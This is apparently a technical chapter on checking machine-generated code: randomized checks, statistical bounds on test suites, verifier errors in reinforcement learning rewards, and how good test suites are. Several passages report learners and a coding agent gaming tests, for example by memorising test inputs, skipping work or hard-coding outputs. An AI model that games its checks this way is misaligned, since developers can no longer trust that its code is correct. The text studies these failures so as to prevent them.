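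### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

Rūsiņš Freivalds found a similar test for one finished product. Given matrices A, B and C, the harness checks whether AB = C as follows:

1. It draws a random column r of zeros and ones.
2. It multiplies B by r, and then A by the result.
3. It multiplies C by r and compares the two columns.

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a program returns 51 instead of 50. If r is (0, 1), multiplying by r gives (22, 50) for the correct product and (22, 51) for the program's output, so the check finds the error. Choosing (1, 1) for r also reveals it, but (1, 0) and (0, 0) do not, so a random trial misses the error half the time.

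Each trial misses any given error with probability at most 1/2. To see why, suppose AB and C differ in column j, and fix every entry of r except the j-th. Changing that entry from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results in at least one row, so the results can match for at most one of the two values. The probability that 20 independent trials all miss the error is therefore at most 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

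A one-in-a-million chance of accepting a wrong answer may still be too high for a learner that tries many candidates. AlphaDev's longest searches covered 12 million programs. If each program gave a wrong answer and each answer went through 20 trials, about 11 could pass. With 40 trials, the chance that even one passes is about 1 in 90,000.

### Checking each answer

Freivalds' check tests one answer, regardless of what program produced it. Blum and Kannan (1995) developed this approach for ordinary programs in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*. For a sorting program, a checker has to establish that the output is in order and that it contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Checking only the order would miss the error made by the 26-instruction program in the previous section, which turned (4, 3, 2, 1) into (2, 2, 3, 4).

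The Schwartz–Zippel lemma gives a quick way to check whether two lists contain the same numbers, counting repeats but ignoring order. For the lists 4, 3, 2, 1 and 2, 2, 3, 4, the checker picks a random x and compares (x−4)(x−3)(x−2)(x−1) with (x−2)(x−2)(x−3)(x−4). At x = 10 these are 3,024 and 2,688, so the lists differ. The two formulas agree only when x is 2, 3 or 4. For lists of a million 32-bit numbers, with x drawn from the numbers below the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 and all arithmetic modulo that prime, the chance of missing a difference is below one in two trillion.

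Some answers are hard to check without help from the program. Suppose a program has to decide whether a group of people can be split between two rooms so that no two enemies share one. If it only answers "no", the checker has no evidence to examine. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys algorithms that return evidence, called a witness, with each answer. Here the witness for "yes" is a list of who goes in each room, and the witness for "no" is a ring containing an odd number of people, each an enemy of the next. The people in such a ring cannot alternate between two rooms, so no split can work. The user can check this without knowing how the program found the ring, or even that one always exists when the answer is "no".

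According to McConnell and colleagues, two developers of LEDA, an algorithm library, adopted this principle after finding a bug in one of its graph programs. The checkers can contain bugs too, but are usually much simpler than the programs they check. Rizkallah's *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification* reports machine-checked correctness proofs for several of LEDA's checkers.

### A checked run is not a checked program

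An accepted answer shows that the program was right on that input, and it says nothing about the next one. During training, a checker spares the developer from working out the expected outputs, but the harness still has to choose the inputs. A developer who wants protection on every input has to ship the checker with the program and keep the reference implementation as a fallback. A wrong answer then costs time instead of reaching the user. The reward should include that cost:

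speedup = reference time ÷ (candidate time + checking time + share of runs rejected × reference time)

Suppose the reference takes 100 milliseconds, the candidate 50 and the check 20, and the check rejects 1% of answers, which the reference then recomputes. The average time is 71 milliseconds, so the speedup is 100/71, or about 1.4, compared with 2 if only the candidate is timed.

When a candidate's speedup is small, the check can take more time than the candidate saves. If time is proportional to the number of multiplications, 20 trials of Freivalds' check take about 12% as long as the usual multiplication of two 500×500 matrices. With the check included, a candidate with a speedup of 1.1 would be slower than the reference. Drawing the entries of the random vector r from a million values instead of two gives about the same protection in one trial, which takes only 0.6% as long as the multiplication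 and so preserves most of the gain. AlphaDev's three-number sort saves a single instruction, so no check would be fast enough to preserve its gain.

Most code has no convenient check. McConnell and colleagues count more than 100 certifying algorithms but acknowledge that for many problems nobody knows one. They also prove that any program can produce weak witnesses without becoming much slower, but their construction requires a formal proof that the program is correct, which the developer lacks. A checker for delivery routes can easily confirm that a route visits every address, but not that it is the shortest. AlphaEvolve also wrote scheduling code for Google's data centres, which has no small check like the 64 equations.

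### Rounding errors and the code itself

Even when all the equations hold, they guarantee correct results only in exact arithmetic. Suppose a₁₁ = 1, a₁₂ = 0, b₁₂ = 1 and b₂₂ = 10¹⁶, so c₁₂ should be 1. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 1 − 10¹⁶ rounds to −10¹⁶ because the format has too few digits to hold the difference. Strassen's m₃ is then −10¹⁶ and m₅ is 10¹⁶, so their sum gives c₁₂ = 0, while the usual method returns 1.

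Dumas and colleagues compare two 48-multiplication methods that both satisfy all 4,096 equations. For each, they calculate a growth factor, which is how many times larger the worst-case error bound becomes each time the program splits the matrices into smaller blocks. The factors are 288 and 148 on one standard measure, compared with 4 for the usual method. After three rounds of splitting, the first method's bound would therefore be about seven times as large as the second's. A reward that counts only multiplications would give the two fast methods the same score, so a developer who cares about accuracy has to specify and measure it separately.

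The equations also check only a list of coefficients, not the code that users run. Fawzi and colleagues converted each of AlphaTensor's methods into a program and compiled it before timing it, and the equations would not catch a mistake in either step. The coefficients themselves can also be wrong by the time somebody uses them. In a published collection of 64,159 files of 23-product methods, Tomar found 1,920 that failed the equations modulo 2, and each became correct when he changed one factor of one product. Rechecking the 729 equations with the coefficients in the final program would catch such errors in well under a second.

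## How much does passing a finite set of tests show?

Most programs can't be verified by checking a short list of equations, so a harness runs them on a sample of inputs and compares the outputs with the right answers. If a program passes on all 3,000 randomly drawn inputs, then with 95% confidence it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 inputs from the same source. This bound holds for a single program written before the tests were drawn. A learner that tries millions of programs needs more tests for the same guarantee, and a learner that trains on the test results can pass any number of tests and still fail on almost all other inputs.

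### The bound for one program

Let ε be the probability that a program fails on a randomly drawn input. It passes one test with probability 1 − ε, so

chance of passing n independent tests = (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn)

To keep this chance at or below some small number δ, the tester needs

n ≥ ln(1/δ) ÷ ε

where ln is the natural logarithm. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, n is about 3,000. As a rule of thumb, n passes without a failure put the failure rate below 3/n with 95% confidence. The number of possible inputs does not appear in the formula, so 3,000 tests show as much about a program with 2²⁵⁶ inputs as about one with a million.

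The 95% figure means that a program with a failure rate of one in 1,000 or more has at most a 5% chance of passing. The chance that a passing program is bad also depends on how many bad programs the learner proposes.

Random testing takes many tests to establish a very low failure rate. For a function of one 32-bit number, a failure rate below one in 2³² means that no input fails. Random testing would need about 12.9 billion tests to support that claim, three times as many as trying every input once, because random draws repeat inputs.

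### Choosing among many candidates

If 12 million candidates, AlphaDev's maximum for one task, each failed on one input in 1,000, about 5% of them, or 600,000, would pass 3,000 tests. The chance that at least one of M bad candidates passes is no more than the sum of their individual chances, which is at most M(1 − ε)ⁿ. Keeping that below δ takes

n ≥ (ln M + ln(1/δ)) ÷ ε

For 12 million candidates this comes to about 19,300 tests, only 6.4 times as many as for one. The harness can use the same 19,300 tests for every candidate, since the sum is an upper limit even when candidates share errors. But the list of candidates must be fixed before the tests are drawn.

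### When the learner has trained on the results

Reinforcement learning breaks that condition, because each new candidate depends on which earlier ones passed. In the extreme case, a program stores the 19,300 test inputs with their correct outputs and returns 0 for everything else. It is certain to pass, however high its failure rate. The formula also fails in less extreme cases, whenever training favours programs whose errors happen to fall on untested inputs.

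Testing on new inputs restores the guarantee. When training ends, the developer can test the final candidate on 3,000 new inputs, or a shortlist of 100 candidates on about 7,600. If a reference implementation can easily produce the correct outputs, the harness can also draw new inputs for every batch during training.

Suppose, though, that the final candidate fails, and the developer trains some more and tries again on the same hidden tests. The number of safe attempts depends on how much the developer learns from each one. If the harness reports only "pass" or "fail" and the developer stops at the first pass, every earlier result was "fail", so there is only one possible sequence of submissions. For up to 1,000 submissions, the formula above then gives about 9,900 tests. If the developer continues after a pass, hoping for a faster program, each new submission can depend on which earlier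 ones passed. With k submissions there are up to 2ᵏ programs to allow for, so ln M becomes k ln 2, and 1,000 submissions require about 696,000 tests.

The same idea underlies a general result in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), that if everything an analyst has learned from a hidden data set can be described briefly, the analyst can overfit it only to a limited extent. More sophisticated ways of answering the analyst's questions need less data. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) discusses an efficient method for which the data needed grow with the square root of the number of questions, which is close to the best any efficient method can do for arbitrary questions about averages. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) gives the equivalent relationship for a reusable test set, where the number of bad hypotheses it can handle grows with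 the square of its size.

Another bound allows the learner to see every test. There are at most 2ᵇ programs that are b bits long, so a developer can treat all of them as candidates:

n ≥ (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ ε

A 100-byte program has 800 bits and needs about 558,000 tests. A program this short cannot store half a million unrelated answers, no matter how the learner found it, unless it can read them from a file. A 10,000-byte program needs about 55 million tests, so in practice the bound is useful only for small programs.

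### What the bound leaves out

The midpoint formula (lo+hi)/2 never fails on arrays of up to a million elements. If the tests are drawn from such arrays, the bound on the failure rate is correct for them, but it gives no information about arrays of a billion elements.

The bound also counts all failures equally. Suppose a program deletes a user's files when its input is one particular 32-bit number. The chance that 3,000 random tests include that number is about one in 1.4 million. Ordinary failures also add up. A service that handles a billion requests a day could fail on fewer than one in 1,000 and still give nearly a million wrong answers daily. Testers can choose dangerous inputs instead of drawing at random, but then (1 − ε)ⁿ no longer describes the chance of passing.

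Finally, the tests have to be drawn independently and unpredictably. A thousand tests that differ only slightly from ten originals may provide little more evidence than the ten. If the harness seeds its random number generator with the same value every time, it generates the same tests, and a learner can fit its programs to them.

### Estimating the risk that remains

Software testers faced a version of this problem long before they used learners. Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, asks what a fuzzing campaign guarantees if it finds no bugs, and when it is safe to stop. *STADS* (2018) proposes an answer from ecology. Just as an insect collector can estimate the chance that the next insect belongs to a species not yet caught, a tester can estimate the probability U that the next input sends the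 program down a path that no earlier input took.

A classical estimate of U, due to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is the number of species caught exactly once divided by the total catch. If 30 of a million inputs each followed a path that no other input took, U is about 30 in a million, and the tester can expect to run about 33,000 more inputs before finding a new path. *STADS* reports a campaign in which U had fallen to about 2 in 100 million after 100 hours, or one new path per 50 million inputs.

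*STADS* interprets 1 − U as the likelihood that bugs are absent, which overstates the evidence for correctness. Every input to (lo+hi)/2 follows the same path, so the Good–Turing estimate of U drops to zero after two tests, even if neither triggers an overflow. U is a good guide to when more tests of the same kind stop being worth running, but a program can still be wrong on paths the tests have covered many times.

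### How many accepted programs are wrong?

Suppose 5% of a learner's candidate programs are correct, and the verifier accepts all of these and 2% of the incorrect ones. Of 10,000 candidates, it accepts all 500 correct ones and 190 of the 9,500 incorrect ones, so 27.5% of the accepted candidates are incorrect. With the same verifier, that share would be about 2% if half of the candidates were correct, and about 80% if only one in 200 were. A test suite that works well for a strong learner may therefore be a poor source of rewards early in training or on hard problems.

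Ranking by speed makes this worse if wrong programs skip work. Suppose 19 of the 190 wrong programs skip so much work that they are the 19 fastest accepted programs. If the speeds of the remaining programs are unrelated to correctness, 46% of the fastest tenth of accepted programs are wrong.

Sampling more candidates until one passes does not lower the 27.5% probability that the passing program is wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that this limits the accuracy of resampling, however much computing power is used. In its experiments on two sets of Python exercises, weaker models produced more false acceptances, and when wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten. A likely reason is that a model solves the easy problems in its first few attempts and is rarely right on the rest, so most of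 the programs that eventually pass on those harder problems are wrong.

Two per cent is optimistic for many real suites. Gupta and Joshi report that 15.30% of the base model's programs that a larger suite rejected had passed the original tests for the exercises Zhang used, though only about half of these were wrong. In SWE-bench Verified, where the tasks are repairs to real software projects, auditors searched deliberately for wrong repairs that passed the tests and found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Tests can also reject correct programs. In the same audit, 61.9% of the replacement tests written by language models were defective and rejected the known correct repair.

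### Random errors and the speed of learning

In the theory of Rad and colleagues, the effect of random errors depends on J, which is 1 minus the two error rates. This is also the difference between a right candidate's chance of a reward and a wrong one's. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, gives right candidates an average advantage J/σ above wrong ones. If p is the probability that the model writes a wrong program for a problem, then in the simplest version of the theory

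rate of change of p = −(learning rate) × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

This is why, when J is positive, errors mainly affect how fast the model learns. If p is exactly 1, the model doesn't improve, because it never writes a correct program for training to reinforce.

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the test verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of held-out problems at the first attempt. The table shows results after 1,410 training steps, each averaged over five runs.

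| False acceptances | False rejections | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The two rows with J = 0.3 differ because σ differs. At the model's initial success rate, a verifier with 70% false rejections accepts about 4% of candidates, which makes σ about 0.19. A verifier with 70% false acceptances accepts 74%, which makes σ about 0.44. By the formula, learning is 2.3 times as fast with the false rejections, but the order reverses once the model is right more than half the time. Rad and colleagues connect the gap to their result for late training, but that result implies that a verifier without false rejections does better, and they measured the opposite. Early training explains the gap better, since even the best model in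 the table was wrong on most problems. For a learner that already solves most of its problems, random false rejections may slow learning more than random false acceptances.

The experiment also stopped too early to show whether the noisy runs would catch up. Many training set-ups penalise a model for moving far from where it started, and the theory predicts a permanent loss under such a penalty. Gupta and Joshi report that in a study with that penalty and a fixed amount of training, random flips lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model.

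### How the errors fall within a group

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* applied its whole-group flips while training Qwen3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 374 short Python problems. In the paper's latest version, the average score late in training stays within one point of the 89.0% reached without errors when up to 20% of groups are flipped. It is 2.0 points below that 89.0% at 30% and drops sharply from 40%. The intervals are wide, and at 20% the true difference could be anywhere from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

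Flipping every verdict in a group is an unusually mild kind of error. If two of eight candidates are right, their advantages are +1.73, and flipping every verdict changes them to −1.73. With 20% of groups flipped, the average is 0.8 × 1.73 − 0.2 × 1.73, which is 60% of the original signal and in the right direction. If instead a single verdict is flipped so that one wrong candidate passes, that candidate gets an advantage of +1.29, the same as the two right ones. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, flipping 10% of groups lowered the best score from 90.0% to 89.1%, while flipping 10% of individual candidates lowered it to 86.4%, though the latter figure is based on only two runs.

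Tolerance of reward errors also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on maths problems that flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions. One Qwen model still reached 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without errors, but a Llama model of similar size collapsed when the rewards for 30% were flipped. Of the 46 studies in their survey that train a model, 44 use Qwen, so the reassuring results may not apply to other models.

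### Wrong answer keys

Some errors recur without giving the learner anything to exploit. If the expected answer to a question is wrong, the verifier rejects the right answer every time and rewards the same wrong one. Earlier work reported that models learn nearly as well from data in which every answer is wrong as from correct data. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that some of those "wrong" answers were right. After they removed these, models trained on wrong answers did 8–10% worse on maths benchmarks than models trained on right ones. Real annotators' mistakes lowered accuracy by 5–12% on the task of turning questions into database queries. Test suites have the same problem whenever an expected output is wrong.

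### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If a developer knows how often the verifier errs, the training code can adjust for it. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give two methods. Their backward correction replaces each reward with

(reward − false-acceptance rate) ÷ J

With 10% false acceptances and 20% false rejections, J is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7, so an accepted candidate gets 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. A correct candidate then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 and an incorrect one averages 0, as they would under a perfect verifier. When J is small, dividing by J magnifies random fluctuations in the reward.

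The forward correction requires only the false-rejection rate. If that rate is 20%, accepted candidates get a weight of 0.2 and rejected ones get −0.8. Correct candidates then average zero, and wrong ones average −0.7 if 10% of them pass, so training pushes the model away from wrong answers. Either correction has to come after the training code computes the advantages, because computing them would cancel an earlier correction.

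Cai and colleagues tested both methods on maths problems. In one experiment, the false-acceptance rate was 20%, and the false-rejection rate was 5% or 45%, depending on the answer's format. A small model's average score on six benchmarks fell from 20.3% to 17.6% after training on the uncorrected rewards, but rose to 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. When they used a real rule-based answer checker, they estimated its false-rejection rate by having a small language model recheck a sample of the rejected answers. Scores were then only 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than with the plain checker across four models.

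These methods treat all accepted candidates alike, so they cannot separate a right program from a wrong one that passes every time, which is the kind of error that matters most for test suites. With the rates above, the wrong program would always get a reward of 1.29, while a right one would average 1 because the verifier sometimes rejects it. Gupta and Joshi found no study that had tried either correction on errors that a learner can exploit. The forward correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys, even with the true error rates.

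### Why exploitable errors are different

If a verifier's errors follow a pattern, the learner can change the error rate by producing that pattern more often, whereas a random error rate stays the same whatever the learner does. To try to predict when this happens, Egashira and colleagues took each pattern, such as a phrase that always triggers acceptance, and averaged the advantages that a perfect verifier would give to the answers containing it. In a group of eight answers with two right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. A pattern that appears in one right and one wrong answer therefore averages about +0.58, while a pattern that appears only in wrong answers averages −0.58.

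A repeat of the decimal-sum experiment used many different three-word phrases as triggers. Common phrases with negative scores led to collapse. Phrases with positive scores, common or rare, spread until nearly every answer contained one, and progress stalled because all answers earned the same reward. Rare phrases with negative scores mostly disappeared and did no harm.

A reward for speed can remove that last protection. Suppose seven of eight candidates are correct with a speedup of 1, and the eighth skips some work, passes the tests and has a speedup of 3. All eight advantages are zero under a pass-or-fail reward, but under a gated speed reward the wrong candidate's advantage is +2.65 and each correct one's is −0.38. Training then makes the shortcut more common and every correct program less common, even if the shortcut was initially rare.

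The initial error rate poorly predicts such outcomes. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one, as harnesses for numerical code often do. By about step 50 it was accepting almost every wrong answer, and progress stalled. When they kept only the upper or lower half of that range, the verifier made fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up worse. The one-sided range seems to have pushed the models towards systematically high or low answers.

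Using a perfect verifier on one step in ten was enough to get past the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it on one step in two. The models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with right answers. Most code has no perfect verifier, but a developer could periodically run a much larger set of fresh tests.

Zhang offers a low-compute way to decide which test suites need that effort. Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. The counts predicted where false acceptances would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst suites removes about half of the false acceptances. The method worked because the untrained models already made the same mistakes, and false acceptances were no more common after 800 training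 steps. The method cannot find errors that a model makes only after learning to write faster code.

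## Which tests find the errors that random inputs miss?

Only 32 of the 4.3 billion 32-bit numbers are powers of two. If a learner has to write a program to recognise them, one that always answers "no" will pass all 3,000 uniformly random tests about 99.998% of the time, and no other program could run faster. Testers do much better when they choose inputs based on the task or the code.

### One function and two ways to find its error

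Suppose the reference implementation takes a whole number x from 0 to 2³² − 1 and works in three lines:

1. If x is 0, answer "no".
2. While x is even, halve it.
3. If x is now 1, answer "yes". Otherwise answer "no".

A learner produces a well-known loop-free shortcut for checking whether x is a power of two. It returns "yes" if x and x − 1, written in binary, have no 1 in the same place. For 8 it compares 1000 with 0111 and returns "yes". For 12 it compares 1100 with 1011, which share a 1, and returns "no". The shortcut is right for every number except 0, which it wrongly classifies as a power of two because 0 has no 1s to share. Uniformly random tests find this error once in 4.3 billion tries on average.

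Boundary-value testing can quickly find errors that random inputs miss. The tester tries the smallest and largest allowed inputs, their neighbours, and any point where the specification changes the required behaviour. This works because programmers often get boundaries wrong, but it misses boundaries that exist only in the code, such as a buffer that overflows at 4,096 items.

Symbolic execution finds the error by analysing the reference. It runs the reference with an unknown x instead of a number, splits in two at every branch, and records the condition that leads each way. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be satisfied, then looks for an input that meets each set of conditions. The first branch gives x = 0, and the two programs give different answers for that input. Each remaining path fixes how many times the loop halves x and whether the result is 1.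 There are 64 paths, so the solver returns 64 inputs. They include all 32 powers of two, so they also expose the program that always answers "no".

Testing one input per path can still miss errors. Almost half of all inputs follow the path for odd numbers other than 1, so a candidate that is wrong only for 1,234,567 would almost certainly pass. Large programs also have too many paths to explore, since 40 independent "if" statements can produce about 1.1 trillion. Instead of testing, a developer could run an equivalence check, which asks the solver for any input on which the two programs differ.

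### Other ways to choose inputs and judge outputs

In property-based testing, the developer writes a rule that must hold for all inputs, and a tool generates inputs to try to break it. When an input breaks the rule, the tool looks for a simpler one that also does. For the power-of-two function, the rules might be that 2ᵏ gives "yes" and that 2ʲ + 2ᵏ gives "no" whenever j and k differ. Because the tool picks exponents instead of values of x, it tests powers of two constantly and quickly exposes the program that always answers "no". But neither rule covers 0, so the shortcut passes.

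Coverage-guided fuzzing changes existing inputs at random, keeps any that reach code no earlier input reached, and goes on changing those. Suppose a program checks the four bytes of a short file one after another. A random file passes all four checks once in 4.3 billion tries, but a fuzzer needs only a few thousand because it keeps each file that gets one check further. It loses this advantage if the program compares all four bytes in a single step. Coverage also provides no guidance in code without branches, such as the power-of-two shortcut. On its own, a fuzzer detects crashes and hangs but not wrong answers.

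Differential testing runs the candidate and a reference implementation on the same input and compares their outputs, using the reference's output as the expected answer. It works with any method of choosing inputs, and a developer who rewards code for speed usually has a reference already. If the reference contains the same error as the candidate, the two outputs agree and the test passes. If a task allows several right answers, a simple comparison rejects correct candidates whose answers differ from the reference's.

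Metamorphic testing checks a relation between a program's answers, so it can be used when the right answers are unknown. A developer may not know the shortest driving time between two towns, for example, but closing a road cannot reduce it. A program that checks whether x is a power of two should give the same answer for x and 2x when x is below 2³¹. This relation catches some errors but neither of the two above. Doubling 0 gives 0, so the shortcut answers "yes" both times, and the program that always answers "no" never changes its answer.

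### Planting errors to test the tests

A developer can measure a test suite by making small changes to a correct program and counting how many of the altered programs, called mutants, the suite catches:

mutation score = mutants caught ÷ mutants that behave differently from the original

The table compares 3,000 uniformly random tests with just four boundary tests, at 0, 1, 2³¹ and 2³² − 1.

| Change to the reference | Effect | Random tests | Boundary tests |
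|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 answers "yes" | Wrong for 0 | Almost always miss it | Catch it at 0 |
| Delete line 2 | "Yes" only for 1 | Almost always miss it | Catch it at 2³¹ |
| Line 3 looks for 3 instead of 1 | "No" for every power of two | Almost always miss it | Catch it at 1 |
| Line 3 accepts anything from 1 up | "Yes" for everything except 0 | Catch it | Catch it at 2³² − 1 |
| Line 1 checks for 0 or less | None, since x is never negative | Does not count | Does not count |

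The random tests score 25% and the four boundary tests score 100%. These scores exclude mutants that behave the same as the original program. Identifying those mutants generally takes human judgement or a proof, because no test can distinguish them from the original.

A high score is useful only if the planted errors resemble the ones a learner makes. The first mutant behaves exactly like the learner's shortcut, although its code looks completely different. But a program that answers "yes" only for 1 and 2³¹ also passes all four boundary tests, and no small change to the reference produces it. Mutation testing assumes that programmers write nearly correct code, and that tests which catch small errors will also catch most larger ones. A learner that gains by skipping work may not fit this assumption. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) shows a coding agent's solution that tried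 every arrangement for inputs up to 3 and printed 0 for anything larger.

Some recent projects ask language models for realistic wrong programs. *VeriContest* (2026) uses two kinds of planted error to check whether specifications are strict enough. A language model writes five plausible but flawed versions of each program, and a standard tool makes others through small mechanical changes. In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) show a model batches of faulty programs and ask for inputs that break them. They then group the tests by which faulty programs each one catches, and choose from every group to avoid near-duplicates.

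Both projects keep a model-written faulty program only if it passes some of the existing tests and fails others. This removes programs that fail every test, but it also removes faulty programs that pass them all, which are the false acceptances a learner could exploit. Finding these requires a second source of verdicts, because the existing tests don't distinguish them from correct programs. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses verdicts from programming-contest sites, which judge submissions with stricter tests that they don't publish in full. Its agent attacks programs that passed a public data set's tests but failed the official ones.

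### How much wrong code do common suites accept?

Contest problems also provided the best-known early measurement of how often tests accept wrong code. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes CodeContests, a data set of such problems that DeepMind's researchers built to train a code-writing model. They checked by hand one accepted solution to each of 50 problems. With the original tests, about 12 per problem, 62% of the accepted solutions were wrong. They then added tests by randomly changing existing inputs, and dropped problems whose tests were too few or all had the same answer. The rate fell to 4%, which is two solutions out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Another 42% of the accepted solutions were correct but too slow for the contest's limits, which is a serious weakness in tests meant to reward speed.

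*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, which greatly enlarged the test suites of a popular set of short Python exercises. Models' scores fell by up to 28.9%.

The 4% figure for CodeContests does not show how often its tests reject correct code. The researchers kept a changed input if 30 correct solutions gave the same output for it, but they did not check whether the problem allowed that input. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that only 67.1% of the generated tests were valid. On more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems examined, the suite rejected at least 90% of correct submissions, and a suite that rejects almost everything will accept little wrong code. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) had already found that, for 35 of 122 problems, some solutions labelled correct failed the tests. Both papers attribute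 these failures to illegal inputs and to tests that accept only one answer where the problem allows several.

Wang and colleagues replaced these tests with ones from a generator, a program that produces inputs of requested sizes and shapes. A second program, the validator, rejects inputs that break the problem's rules, and a third, the checker, decides whether an alternative answer is acceptable. A language model writes all three programs. In *CodeContests-O*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also run the tests on programs known to be correct or incorrect, show the model which verdicts were mistaken, and have it revise the generator up to three times.

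The table shows the share of wrong programs that each suite caught and the share of correct programs that it rejected, as reported by two groups. HardTests is another suite from 2025, and CodeContests++ is CodeContests+ plus the tests from Shi and colleagues' agent. Shi and colleagues' figures are for problems with a single correct answer.

| Suite | Caught (Cai, Zhu and colleagues) | Wrongly rejected | Caught (Shi and colleagues) | Wrongly rejected |
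|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 81.5% | 14.8% | 76.3% | 1.0% |
| HardTests | 89.2% | 31.9% | 79.3% | 1.7% |
| CodeContests+ | 89.4% | 16.2% | 85.7% | 4.0% |
| CodeContests-O | 90.9% | 10.6% | – | – |
| CodeContests++ | – | – | 96.3% | 4.1% |

The groups disagree most about false rejections, and their rates for HardTests differ by a factor of 19. Much of this difference probably comes from how the programs were judged, not from the tests. Shi and colleagues removed illegal inputs first, ran only C++ programs, and copied the contest site's compiler settings. Labels can also be wrong, and Chambon and colleagues point out that when a supposedly correct program fails a new test, the fault may lie in the test, the label or the problem.

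Adding more tests of the same kind helped only a little. When Cai, Zhu and colleagues compared versions of CodeContests+ with an average of 25 and 97 tests per problem, the share of wrong programs caught rose from 86.0% to 89.4%. Shi and colleagues' targeted tests reduced the share of wrong programs that passed from 14.3% to 3.7%. Both suites have an advantage in these comparisons because their makers wrote the tests using known wrong submissions to the same problems. *AetherCode* (2025) reports a suite, partly written by experts, that correctly classifies all of its collected solutions. None of these figures measures how well a suite catches new errors that a learner discovers during training.

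The missed errors had a modest effect on benchmark scores. Five model configurations scored between 1.7 and 3.5 percentage points lower on Shi and colleagues' stricter tests. The choice of test suite can matter more in training. Cai, Zhu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with each suite and tested it on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems. It scored 27.1% after training with CodeContests, 29.6% with CodeContests+ and 34.6% with CodeContests-O. It scored 26.5% with HardTests, although HardTests catches about as many wrong programs as CodeContests+. A plausible reason is that HardTests rejects correct programs at a high rate, but the evidence is weak because there is only one reported score per suite.

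Zhang, Yan and colleagues try to reduce the effect of false rejections with a graded reward. A program that passes every test gets 1.1, one that passes none gets −0.1, and the rest get 0.1 times the fraction of tests they pass. If one of 200 tests is faulty and rejects every correct program, two correct candidates in a group of eight pass 199 tests and get 0.0995, while six wrong ones that pass 100 get 0.05. Because the training code divides by the group's standard deviation, this small difference still gives the correct candidates an advantage of +1.73. Under a pass-or-fail reward, all eight would get 0 and the model would learn nothing from them. When no candidate is correct, the same calculation favours the one that passes the most tests. In their experiments, better tests raised a model's LiveCodeBench score from 65.4% to 67.8%, and the graded reward added about half a point.

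### Can a model test its own code?

A model that writes both the code and the tests can misread the problem the same way in both, so that the wrong program passes the wrong tests. Training the two skills together can make this worse if the reward for tests is poorly designed. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a tester rewarded whenever correct programs pass its tests can write trivial ones. If the tester is instead rewarded whenever programs fail, it can write tests with wrong expected answers.

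Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, avoid both problems by checking every test against a reference solution. They train one model to write both code and tests, in two stages. In the first stage, a test earns a reward if the reference solution gives the answer the test expects. In the second, the test must also fail a particular wrong program taken from the model's own recent attempts. A small model can't start with the second stage because it almost never writes such a test, so it gets almost no reward to learn from.

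The generated tests never determine the coder's reward in this method. Existing tests do that, and the model's own tests only help to choose among finished programs. The program that passes the most tests wins. For N candidates and K tests, Xu and colleagues prove that, if at least one candidate is right,

chance of choosing a wrong program ≤ (N − 1) × e^(−K(δ−α)²/2)

Here α is the share of tests with a wrong expected answer, and δ is the share that are correct and catch the hardest-to-catch wrong candidate. The proof requires independent tests and a δ greater than α. With 16 candidates and 16 tests, as in some of the paper's experiments, the bound is uninformative unless δ exceeds α by more than 0.58. It is more useful for showing how testing can fail. If the tester shares the coder's blind spot, δ is zero for that error, and no number of tests will help.

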